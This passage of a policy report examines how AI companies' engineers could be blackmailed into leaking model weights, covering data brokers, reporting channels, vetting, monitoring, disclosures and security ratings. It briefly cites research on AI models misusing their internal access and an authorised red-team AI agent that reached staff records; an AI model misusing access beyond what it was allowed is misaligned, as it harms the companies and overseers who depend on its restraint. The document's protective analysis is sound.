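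The public knows little about the scale of these purchases. Sherman (2026) writes in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* that the US intelligence community published its first report on its commercial data purchases in September 2026, with figures on sensitive data and some of the spending. He argues that federal law enforcement should also have to disclose what it buys.

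Bloomberg Government's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026) reports that generative AI firms are among the buyers named in the state's register. This gives those firms a conflict of interest if they also want brokers to stop selling their employees' data. An AI company with that aim could begin by checking whether it buys data from any of the brokers involved.

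A home government can also use purchased data to pressure AI staff. Unlike a foreign service, it can open an investigation, question someone at the border or refuse to renew a visa. A location history might reveal a minor offence or an undisclosed relationship that makes a threat to use these powers more effective. There is no public evidence that a US agency has done this to an AI company's employee, but governments do want things that AI companies refuse. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon clashed publicly with Anthropic over the company's limits on military uses of its models. Laws against selling to foreign buyers offer no protection here, and an employee who reports the threat to the authorities may be reporting it to the same government that made it.

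### The case for banning the sale outright

Uren argues that the United States should clamp down on creating and selling precise location data, as well as on how agencies use it. For AI staff, the main advantage of a general ban is that brokers would not have to work out who was behind an order. The ban would block sales to criminals and extremists as well as states. Brokers who could no longer profit from location histories would also have less reason to keep files that a hacker could steal.

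Advertisers argue, fairly, that a ban on selling location data would favour the largest platforms, which collect their own. They also object that the data helps pay for free apps and lets local businesses reach people nearby, but a restaurant can advertise to people in its neighbourhood without anyone selling a year of their overnight locations.

The objection from police is harder to answer, because purchased data can produce a lead when there is no suspect, as in the Tucson burglaries. Since 2018 the Supreme Court has generally required police to get a warrant before demanding a customer's location history from a phone operator, but agencies avoid that step when they buy similar data from a broker. Uren accepts that such searches are valuable to investigators but wants strong authorisation and oversight.

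Requiring police to get a warrant for location data that apps and operators already hold would protect AI staff better than banning brokers from selling to anyone except the police. The ban would stop many hostile buyers, but brokers would still have to collect everyone's movements to have something to sell, and a hacker could still steal the files. With a warrant requirement, no separate industry would need to keep copies.

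Europe's experience suggests that even a strict law may change little without enforcement. A ban on sales should be easier to enforce than a consent rule, since an investigator would need to prove only that a sale took place, not what millions of people had agreed to. Brokers abroad would still be hard to reach, and old files would keep circulating.

Congress has not passed such a ban. Senator Elizabeth Warren and several colleagues proposed one in 2022 that covered health and location data. In April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 for a bill to stop government agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate did not pass it, and it would not have affected private buyers. Licata wants Congress to write the Justice Department's rule into statute so that no administration can quietly drop it.

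A ban on location sales would also leave people-search sites free to publish home addresses, which are the more urgent danger to employees' physical safety. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, proposed limiting the sale of names and addresses taken from credit agencies' files, one of the sources brokers use. It withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

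## Helping staff report pressure without punishing them for it

A blackmailer loses leverage once the secret is out, and has less of it when exposure would do less harm. An employer determines much of that harm, even though it cannot control what a blackmailer knows. If an AI company would dismiss an engineer over a hidden debt, a blackmailer can threaten her job as well as her reputation.

American espionage cases offer some support for this. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) updates the PERSEREC figures to cover 209 offenders. Coercion was the only or main motive for five of the 68 who began before 1980, and for none of the 141 who began later. Herbig's explanation is that two kinds of leverage had largely disappeared by the 1990s: relatives trapped behind the Iron Curtain, and the threat to expose someone as gay. The US government had long refused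 security clearances to gay people, partly because they could be blackmailed, but this policy made them easier to blackmail because exposure threatened their careers. The numbers are very small, though, and the decline began before the 1990s.

An employee who receives a threat has to compare two bad outcomes. Suppose she rates exposure of her secret at 10, losing her job and visa at 40, and prison for helping a blackmailer at 100. If she reports the threat, she thinks there is an even chance that the blackmailer will publish and an even chance that the company will dismiss her:

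0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25

If she complies, she thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of getting caught:

0.1 × 100 = 10

She therefore complies. If she believes a promise that cuts the chance of dismissal to 5 per cent, her expected loss from reporting falls to 7 and she is better off calling for help. The numbers are invented, but some staff can lose far more than a salary if they are dismissed. In the United States, an engineer on an H-1B work visa generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country.

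A reporting channel has to be worth using even for someone who has already given in once, because reporting gets harder after the first favour. A careful blackmailer will ask for something small, since an employee who provides it then has a second secret, one that directly concerns her employer. Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the US embassy in Moscow, went to the embassy in Vienna and confessed that the KGB had recruited him, according to ADST's *Caught in a Honeypot* (2014), an oral history of American diplomacy. His spying had begun about eleven months before his arrest, by Herbig's dates.

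An employer's support cannot guarantee that the secret stays hidden. ABC News' *U.S. Protests Russian 'Sex Tape' Used to Smear American Diplomat* reports that in 2009 Kyle Hatcher, an American diplomat in Moscow, rejected what US officials called a Russian blackmail approach, and that a video supposedly showing him with prostitutes then appeared online. The ambassador protested to the Russian government and defended him on television. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says Diplomat Caught in Sex Smear* reports that the ambassador said State Department experts had found the video to be fake and Hatcher had done nothing wrong. That made Hatcher easy to defend, but a company should decide in advance that it will also stand by an employee when the video is real.

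### What a reporting channel needs

Blackmailers set deadlines, so someone with the authority to book a hotel or call the police has to be reachable by phone at night and at weekends. That person should not be the employee's manager, who decides on her pay and promotion and may be the person she least wants to tell.

The channel also needs a written promise, and the promise must be narrow enough for the company to keep.

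| What a report will not cost | What it may still cost |
|---|---|
| Job, pay or promotion because of the private fact itself | Some access for a time, on full pay |
| Visa sponsorship | Time spent with lawyers and police |
| Privacy from managers and colleagues | Telling the few people who must act, and the police if someone is in danger |
| Discipline for a minor breach under threat, if she reports it promptly | Consequences for a serious breach, and any prosecution, which the company cannot prevent |

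An anonymous line, such as the Department of Commerce's staff line, is useful for a worried colleague, but a person under threat usually has to give their name to get the help they need. Colleagues are also reluctant to report each other. In a 1994 American poll that Herbig describes, people split evenly between reporting a colleague's security violation at once and first advising the colleague to stop. In later focus groups, people said they would report behaviour that was serious and clearly linked to security. A company should therefore ask staff to report specific events, such as a stranger requesting access or mentioning someone's family, rather than anything odd.

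Relatives should be able to call too. Ukrainska Pravda's *SBU* (2016) reports a claim by Ukraine's security service that Russian intelligence approached a cipher officer at Ukraine's Moscow embassy through a former classmate, offered to help with the officer's property in Crimea, and threatened to have his son conscripted if he refused. The claim comes from one side of a conflict, but it shows how a threat can reach an employee through someone who has no access to anything sensitive. An AI company can pay for a relative's hotel, lawyer or flight, but it can do much less for a parent threatened by their own government.

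The company should know whom to call at the police or the counterintelligence service before it needs them. If the pressure comes from an agency of the employee's own government, the company should call an outside lawyer first.

### From the first message to closure

When an employee reports pressure, the company should deal with physical safety first, because an attack could come within hours. It should then preserve the evidence, change the employee's access without drawing attention, arrange legal advice and personal support, and finally plan their return to normal work.

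Suppose an engineer on a work visa is on a team of 20 people who can copy the model weights. At ten on a Saturday night, a stranger sends her a list of eleven times her phone was at an addiction clinic, along with a photograph of her sister's front door. He wants her to send a screenshot showing who approves copies of the weights by nine on Monday morning.

The engineer calls the reporting line at eleven. The duty officer asks whether anyone is in danger, books a hotel for her sister's family and calls the company's police contact. He tells the engineer not to reply, pay or delete anything. A technician copies the messages with their times and sender details, and nobody asks her why she went to the clinic.

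On Sunday the security team stops her from copying the weights on her own by requiring a second approver for all 20 people on her team, and describes the change as planned maintenance. Her accounts and badge still work, so neither her colleagues nor the blackmailer can tell that she has reported him. The company pays for a lawyer who represents her, not the company, and an immigration lawyer confirms that her visa is safe while she remains employed.

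On Monday she goes to work as usual and sends the blackmailer a stalling reply that she drafted with the police. The Tesla employee also kept meeting his recruiter while agents gathered evidence. On Thursday the blackmailer loses patience and emails the list of clinic visits to three of her colleagues. The company asks the colleagues to delete the email and tell no one about it, offers her counselling and leaves her job unchanged. The messages stop after three weeks, and the police never identify the sender.

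In the sixth week, someone outside her reporting line checks the access logs, finds nothing unusual and closes the case. She gets all her duties back, and the two-person rule stays in place for everyone. The company helps her sister remove her address from people-search sites, keeps a short record of dates and decisions, and destroys its copy of the clinic list once the police no longer need it.

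Suspending her on Saturday night would have protected the weights a few hours sooner. But a deactivated badge and an automatic email reply would have started rumours, and if the blackmailer had asked her to prove she still had access, he would have realised that she had talked. He could then have published at once or moved on to one of the other 19, and the police would have lost a conversation they might have traced. Those 19 would also have learned that a colleague reported a threat and disappeared from work the next day, so the next one to be threatened might well have kept quiet.

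An immediate block is still right if she has already handed over her password or if the logs show that data is being copied. If a company has not prepared a less visible way to limit access, suspension may be its only option.

### What past cases say about vetting

Some threatened employees will never report the threat, so companies also try to identify vulnerable people in advance. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary commercial background checks cannot reveal who is susceptible to blackmail. It recommends that AI companies adapt parts of the government clearance process, which examines finances, foreign contacts, drug use, mental health treatment and social media. It also recommends repeating checks periodically and when someone's access changes. It acknowledges that overly strict rules can slow research and put off talented people.

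Government agencies already vet their staff this way, with mixed results. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about AI models that misuse their access, but it lists six human insiders as precedents. Five had access to classified information, including Robert Hanssen of the FBI, Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency and Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency. According to Herbig, Hanssen began spying in 1979, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 2001. No public evidence suggests that any of the six acted under coercion. The list shows that a clearance is no guarantee, though it can't show how many spies the vetting kept out. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) likewise concludes that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch.

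The warning signs are real but weak. About a third of the 209 offenders Herbig studied reportedly had trouble with debt. An immediate financial crisis seems to have triggered the spying in 8 per cent of cases, a conflict at work or in private life in another 8 per cent, and a threat to the person or their family in only two cases. The public sources often lacked such details, so the true figures may be higher.

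These figures cover only spies, so they do not show how common the same problems are among honest people. Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 employees would do harm, and that 10 per cent of the honest ones have debt trouble. At Herbig's rate, one or two of the five would be in debt, along with about 500 honest colleagues. A company that treated debt as a sign of guilt would wrongly suspect about 300 honest employees for each harmful one it identified.

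Herbig also describes a comparison of spies with people who sabotaged their employers' computers. In most cases, stressful events, including punishment at work, had contributed to the spying or sabotage. Other research she reviews identifies dismissals and retirements as high-risk times. Treating an employee harshly after they admit to a problem could therefore create the kind of grievance a company fears.

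### A hundred false alarms

The same arithmetic applies to any screening test. Take the 5 true cases among 5,000 staff, and a test that catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else:

0.80 × 5 = 4 true cases caught

0.02 × 4,995 = about 100 false alarms

Only one in 26 flagged employees is a true case, and the test misses one of the five true cases. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08 per cent, one twenty-fifth of the rate assumed here. Coerced employees would be even harder to find, because they are the least common kind of insider according to *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*.

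A 2 per cent false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested language models as insider-threat detectors on synthetic company records. Two models had identical overall scores, but one wrongly flagged 2.1 per cent of the harmless baseline and the other 81.3 per cent. At the higher rate, a company with 5,000 staff would have more than 4,000 false alarms. Polygraphs do not solve the problem. The National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002) advised the US government not to rely on them to screen staff because the results are too inaccurate. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) warned that such screening might stall or sacrifice the careers of many loyal employees to improve the odds of catching one threat.

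Automatic monitoring of computer activity produces even more alerts because it assesses each event rather than each person. *Facade* (2024) gives the example of a large company that logs 10 million events a day, where a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would produce 10,000 false alarms. Analysts dealing with that many may miss a real threat.

Monitoring works better when it is limited to a few dangerous actions. If a company's staff copy model weights 200 times a month, a 2 per cent false-alarm rate produces four false alarms, few enough for someone to check every alert by asking the engineer and the second approver. These checks can catch a coerced employee without anyone knowing about her debts or clinic visits. They would miss a researcher who explains an idea over the phone, so protecting algorithmic insights depends much more on staff asking for help.

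### Objections to searching and watching staff

Vetting can create the material that blackmailers want. *Workplace Surveillance and Insider Threat Risk Management* (Gelman, Hastings and colleagues, 2026) describes how managers at the clothing chain H&M in Nuremberg kept notes on employees' health and family problems. The notes accidentally became visible across the company, and a German regulator fined H&M €35.3 million. If an AI company recorded its engineers' debts, affairs and therapy, its files would be far more valuable to blackmailers. Staff who expected the company to use those files against them would also have another reason to hide a problem.

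Gelman and colleagues would limit insider-threat tools to behaviour at work, leaving out personality traits, protected characteristics such as ethnicity, and private activities. Gekker and colleagues instead recommend broad vetting. The narrower approach is better for most staff, since broad searches produce many false alarms and create a file of private information that could be used against them. Deeper checks are easier to justify for a team of 20 who can copy the weights, especially if an outside body does them and gives the company only its conclusion. Even then, a past illness or a debt under control should not count against anyone, or applicants will learn to conceal both.

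Another objection is that suspicion will fall on foreign-born staff. Of the 67 offenders in Herbig's data who began offending after 1990, 66 per cent were born in the United States. The rest were naturalised citizens, who were overrepresented, since they make up roughly a tenth of American adults. But these later cases include breaches of export controls and unregistered work for foreign governments, offences in which foreign ties are more likely.

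Birthplace is nearly useless for identifying a spy. According to the Cato Institute (2021), about one in 2.2 million foreign-born residents was caught spying, or breaking a related law, in an average year. That rate may understate the risk at AI companies, because their staff have access to more worth stealing than most people do and some spies are never caught. But even if the risk were a thousand times higher, a company with 2,000 foreign-born employees would expect about one case a year, so suspecting employees because of their birthplace would be wrong for the other 1,999.

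Suspicion would also discourage reports from the people most exposed to pressure through relatives abroad. The company should set checks by role, so that everyone with the same access answers the same questions, and offer all staff help with threats to relatives. It can test whether it is being fair by comparing the share of its inquiries that concern foreign-born employees with their share of staff in the same roles.

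Monitoring can also silence whistleblowers. Pistillo and colleagues count Snowden and Chelsea Manning as insider cases, but many people regard both as whistleblowers, and a company's security team might also treat a researcher who warns a regulator about an unsafe model as an insider case. On its reporting page, DITMAC, the US Defense Department's insider-threat centre, directs whistleblowers to the department's inspector general. An AI company can similarly direct safety complaints to its board or an outside lawyer, and bar its insider-risk team from trying to identify the people who make them.

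Someone outside the security team needs to enforce that rule. Before the team opens an employee's messages, this reviewer should see a written, work-related reason, and the employee should be able to respond to any finding before it affects their job. The company should also tell staff what it monitors, as several states, including New York, already require. Gelman and colleagues concede that open monitoring may push a deliberate thief towards other methods. But it can help a coerced engineer, because she can truthfully tell the blackmailer that she cannot copy the weights without someone noticing.

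## What AI companies are known to do, and how outsiders rate it

In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its staff after they join, and said that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there and probably would again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*). The prospectus became public on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

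Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that shareholders can't sue them for hiding something. The warning about pressure shows that Anthropic considered the danger, but it doesn't show that anyone has threatened an employee. The false applications are stronger evidence, because Anthropic said they had already happened.

### What each company has disclosed

Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies' own statements and from press reports based on unnamed sources. In the table, "promised" means that the company has signed the part of the European code of practice that covers insiders. "Unknown" means that the evidence described here doesn't settle the point, since a company may well pay for something like an engineer's house alarm without disclosing it.

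| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access to weights | Stated: two people must approve | Stated: strict access controls | Stated: controls matched to RAND's levels | Stated: small teams only, for models it rates as high-risk | Stated: enough to stop a motivated thief without state backing |
| Vetting | Stated: "strict" | Promised | Promised | Unknown | Promised |
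| Insider-risk staff | Stated; press reports hires from US intelligence | Stated: programme covers insiders; press reports hires from the CIA | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Physical protection of offices | Stated: security operations centre | Press: separated areas and turnstiles | Unknown | Press: one closed building | Unknown |
| Home and family protection | Unknown | Unknown | Stated, for the parent company's chief executive | Stated, for the chief executive and his family | Unknown |
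| Removal of personal data | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The two entries on home protection concern chief executives because American disclosure rules generally treat their personal security as part of their pay. No such rule makes a company disclose any security it provides for an engineer who can copy the weights. Meta has disclosed a yearly allowance of $14 million for the security of Mark Zuckerberg and his family. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, disclosed spending about $8 million on protecting Sundar Pichai in 2024.

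Chinese developers are hard to compare on these points. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, compared the published safety policies of twelve developers in 2025, none of them Chinese. Many Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models, so a thief has no reason to threaten anyone for those, but unreleased models and methods are still worth stealing. The most specific report is from March 2025, when the technology site The Information wrote that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some researchers' passports to stop them from travelling abroad. This may keep foreign spies away from the researchers, but it also gives their employer leverage over them.

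### Who can reach the weights

Anthropic has published the most detail about its security controls. In May 2025 it described more than 100 of them, including a rule that two people must authorise access to model weights and a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The limit works because weight files are so large. If a file held one terabyte and a thief could send out one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying it would take almost 12 days. A coerced employee would have to act normally throughout, while the company had a chance to notice the theft.

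*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an outside analysis from 2026, credits Anthropic with some measures that approach RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4), including one that lets computers run only approved programs. Anthropic's limit on data transfer speeds falls short of SL4 because it is enforced in the network, whereas RAND wants it built into the hardware. The analysis found some evidence that OpenAI is taking similar steps, but much less public detail.

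Anthropic nevertheless described "sophisticated insiders" as outside the scope of its current safeguards in its August 2026 risk report, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy, which ties its security to its models' abilities, defined such an insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. If that definition still holds, it covers every engineer a blackmailer would most want to reach. It may also cover some employees of the cloud companies whose machines run the models, though people dispute how many.

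Anthropic has kept revising the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current version, and it had issued two other revisions since late April. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the third version because it required protection against insiders. In that version, Anthropic also recommended that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and named SL4. This recommendation is weaker than a promise about Anthropic's own security, and the August admission suggests that Anthropic had not yet met the recommended standard.

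The other companies have published less on this point. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, a comparison from 2025, summarises OpenAI's plan in terms such as layered security and access management, and Google DeepMind's as controls based on RAND's work. These summaries are too general to show whether one coerced person could copy a model.

Google's controls have failed against an insider at least once. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI trade secrets to benefit China. Prosecutors said he pasted text from internal files into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Nobody is known to have threatened him, but a coerced engineer could have used the same method.

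### Hiring former spies and detectives

Insider-risk teams at Anthropic and OpenAI are growing quickly, judging by job advertisements. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives counts by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. Anthropic advertised 33 jobs related to insider threats in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI advertised 22 in 2026, up from nine in 2025. The advertisements show only that the companies intend to hire, and a former Secret Service agent quoted in the article doubts that either can find enough people.

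In early 2024 OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience. In 2026 it advertised for someone with eight years' experience and a US security clearance, who could spend months piecing together evidence from logs, interviews and suppliers. Anthropic's advertisement comes closest to addressing the threat of coercion, because its investigator would assess whether outsiders were targeting staff as well as check on the staff themselves.

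Some of the recruits have come from the intelligence services. According to Constantin, the Financial Times reported on 24 November that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited intelligence officers for "internal risk" jobs. The newspaper relied on a person familiar with each company's plans. Other appointments are public. In August 2025, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic's advisory council includes David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

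Former intelligence officers know how a recruiter approaches a target, which most engineers don't. But an employee under pressure from an American agency may find them less reassuring, since the person taking the report may have worked for that agency. This is another reason for the company to have an outside lawyer staff can call.

OpenAI and Meta also restrict who can enter parts of their offices. OpenAI keeps some projects in "tented spaces" behind turnstiles and separates rooms for outside visitors from rooms for private meetings. Only approved people can enter Meta's Superintelligence Lab building in Menlo Park, and even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit. These barriers reduce what a coerced employee can overhear outside their own project, so they protect algorithmic insights better than most software controls.

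These teams will get little help from staff who fear them. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to press reports that Huxiu summarises, security staff investigating a leak had opened the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages to an outside researcher. All three denied leaking, and OpenAI said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, colleagues who heard about it may now be less willing to hand over their phones for an exposure audit, or to report blackmail if the evidence is on their phones.

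### A way in through the personnel software

An attacker may not need a data broker if the employer's own suppliers expose staff data. The security company Cathedral, working under Anthropic's programme for outside testers, targeted the third-party software that Anthropic used for personnel, customers and IT. Huxiu reports that Cathedral's AI agent took less than 12 hours to reach meeting notes, staff pay, job offers and internal messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic replied that the test had affected a limited number of systems and no model weights or code.

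A recruiter could use pay records to judge how large a bribe would tempt an employee. Job offers often include a home address, although nobody has reported that Cathedral saw any. Removing an engineer from 40 people-search sites achieves little if a personnel supplier stores her current address with weaker security, so the company should include suppliers in its exposure audits.

In April 2026, on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release of its Mythos Preview model, a group of unauthorised users reportedly reached the model through access the company had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats that breach as the most serious of three lapses in two months. The other two were a misconfigured website that revealed the model early and the accidental publication of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

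### The warnings at OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that staff had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the version of the story AsiaOne published in November 2026, they say employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board. Some came away believing management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

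Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, and anyone with access could read the details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. The shared repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, but an AI agent can now search it quickly. Such broad access gives an attacker more people to target. If a thousand people can read a method, the attacker needs to coerce only the most vulnerable of them, who may never have worked on it.

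OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states, and keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the shared repository doesn't contain the model weights. One of the five sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Another source said that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive, had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security in August.

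The five former employees' account fits the company's own actions, since it probably would not have moved so many engineers if it thought its security was already good enough. Still, they are a small part of a large company and may have grievances. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. If he is right, warnings alone won't change much, and outside requirements matter more.

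### What the European code and California require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect those models, and the physical systems that hold them, with adequate cybersecurity. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Signatories must specify which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. The code also calls for background checks on employees and contractors who could gain access to unreleased weights, or for an equivalent measure.

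Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duties concerning insiders, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, works mainly through disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must include how they keep unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by "internal or external parties". This duty doesn't mention coercion, but it covers coerced employees because they are internal parties. However, the law doesn't set a minimum standard, and a company can leave out details to protect its security or trade secrets.

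SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a blackmailed engineer copied a model's weights and nobody had yet used them to hurt anyone, the company might not have to report the theft under that provision. The public record of coercion at AI companies could therefore stay empty for a while even if a case occurred.

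Both sets of rules concentrate on weights, and neither requires a company to protect an employee's home address or location history. Their protections for people who report problems also fit a blackmail victim poorly, because they weren't written for employees who report threats against themselves. SB 53 shields certain employees who warn of catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's published policy against retaliation covers people who report breaches of its scaling policy.

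### Tracing the below-level-3 rating

In early December 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI and Anthropic fall short of SL3 on RAND's scale. The reports stem from a Financial Times article of 4 December, which cited two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Faisal writes that these people placed both companies "at or just below" SL3. Some retellings made the claim stronger. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) says "at or below" in the text, but its opening summary puts both companies below SL3.

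Anthropic disputed the description and identified the assessor as RAND, which it said had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. No public version of the assessments is known, so outsiders can't check which controls RAND examined or what evidence it used. An assessor without access might miss controls that a company keeps secret, or wrongly believe that other controls work. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

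Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". She may have seen the same assessments as the two unnamed people, so her statement may not be independent confirmation. Still, months earlier, *Closing the AI Security Gap* had placed the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic conceded in August that its security was not good enough for its more capable models, and that no frontier developer's was. The sources therefore disagree only about whether the companies barely reach SL3 or fall just short of it.

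Most headlines were about Chinese hackers, but the rating also matters for coercion, because SL3 is the level at which a system can probably stop insiders as well as criminal gangs. A company that doesn't fully meet SL3 can't claim to be safe from a blackmailed engineer. However, the rating covers the whole company, which could miss SL3 because of careless suppliers even if its rule that two people must approve every copy works perfectly. To judge the risk from one coerced employee, an assessor would need the results for each control.

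Rosen thinks that to improve, the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. She accepts that this could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, argues that the companies could do much more and that the government should make them do it. The complaints at OpenAI strengthen her case, because a company that slows down on its own falls behind its rivals.

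### Watching activists to protect staff

To protect its staff from violence, a company has to find out who might attack them, which can mean watching people who have done nothing wrong. Boguslaw described such work at Anthropic in the American Prospect in September 2026, drawing on job advertisements and a podcast interview with two of the company's security managers. Anthropic didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

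In the interview, one manager described an executive's visit to a large city where activists were planning a protest. The company gets alerts from Samdesk, a firm that detects events as they happen, which gave it about an hour's notice that the organisers had brought the protest forward. Security staff took the executive by another route to a service entrance. A job advertisement for an intelligence specialist, paid up to $230,000 a year, listed activism alongside terrorism, crime and hostile states as threats to "identify, assess, track, and investigate".

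Anthropic also told the Wall Street Journal in July that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". According to the newspaper, the company's security staff had already been tracking several of the people involved in incidents the company reported to the police. In one case, the company told San Francisco police that a man had written to Claude saying he had bought a rifle and had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "in his sights". The man told a local newspaper that he was joking. Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing its own policy.

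Boguslaw calls this "pre-crime" policing. The label seems unfair in the rifle case, because few security teams would ignore a message like that in a year when someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home. It fits the advertisement better, since most activists never threaten anyone, and a file on a peaceful critic adds little to an employee's safety. A security team needs only the time and place of a protest to change an executive's route. Keeping a file on a person requires a stronger reason, such as a threat, a visit to someone's home or an attempt to find an employee's address.

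Nothing in Boguslaw's account suggests that Anthropic has bought location data on activists, but a security team could use a broker's data to find out who had stood outside the chief executive's house. The company would then be using the method it fears others will use against its staff, and paying the same brokers. A company should have a written policy against buying such data that also covers its contractors, and should set a date for deleting files on people who turn out to be harmless.

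Guards may contribute more to everyday safety than predictions do. The union that represents guards at OpenAI's and Anthropic's offices announced in September that the guards had authorised a strike over pay, and its president asked who could survive in San Francisco on $22 an hour. Full-time, that is about $46,000 a year, a fifth of the top salary for the intelligence specialist. Anthropic advised its staff to work from home. Guards can let a stranger through a door, so a company that leaves them short of money adds a bribery risk.

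### What an outside assessor should ask to see

An assessor first needs internal access, because Anthropic could dismiss RAND's rating on the grounds that RAND lacked it. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers access to its internal systems similar to an employee's. That arrangement concerns the safety of AI models, but the company could open its insider-risk controls to assessors in the same way. RAND has described several bodies that could certify developers' security, including an industry consortium and a government programme for companies that sell to federal agencies.

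For coercion in particular, the assessor should ask for:

- the number of people who can copy the weights, and the number who can do so alone, including administrators and cloud providers' staff;
- the log of every copy in the past year, with its second approver;
- the rules for who can read research code and documents, and a test of them from an ordinary account;
- the written promise to employees who report threats, and the number of reports received;
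- a record of how fast the company responded to a report or a drill, and whether colleagues noticed;
- the share of high-risk staff who have accepted an exposure audit, and the date when the company destroyed the detailed results;
- a list of suppliers that hold staff addresses or pay records;
- the rules for opening files on employees and on outsiders.

The assessor should test these answers where possible, for example by calling the reporting line at eleven on a Saturday night to see whether anyone with authority picks up. The assessor should also check the whole copying log, because a sample could miss the few copies that lacked a second approver.

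A lack of reported threats may only mean that staff don't trust the reporting line, and an anonymous survey would help to check this. Automatic monitoring can also have gaps that aren't obvious from its description. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the company reviews its internal use of its models, mainly to catch a model that misbehaves. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside reader's commentary, points out that this review doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters. A coerced employee could use an internal AI tool to search for secrets, as Alfozan, the engineer accused of planting a recorder, allegedly did at OpenAI, so the assessor should find out whether anyone would notice.

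The assessor doesn't need anyone's name, address or medical history, and shouldn't leave with a list of who can copy the weights. The assessor can publish whether a control works without revealing how an attacker could get past it.

None of the company statements described above mentions commercial location data. The companies may be dealing with it privately, or in documents that few people have read, so the omission doesn't prove neglect. The assessor should ask the company whether it has switched off the advertising ID on the phones it owns, whether it helps staff and their families with their own phones, and whether it buys location data itself. The assessor should then check a few randomly chosen company phones for the setting that left the advertising ID on in the Pentagon's phones.
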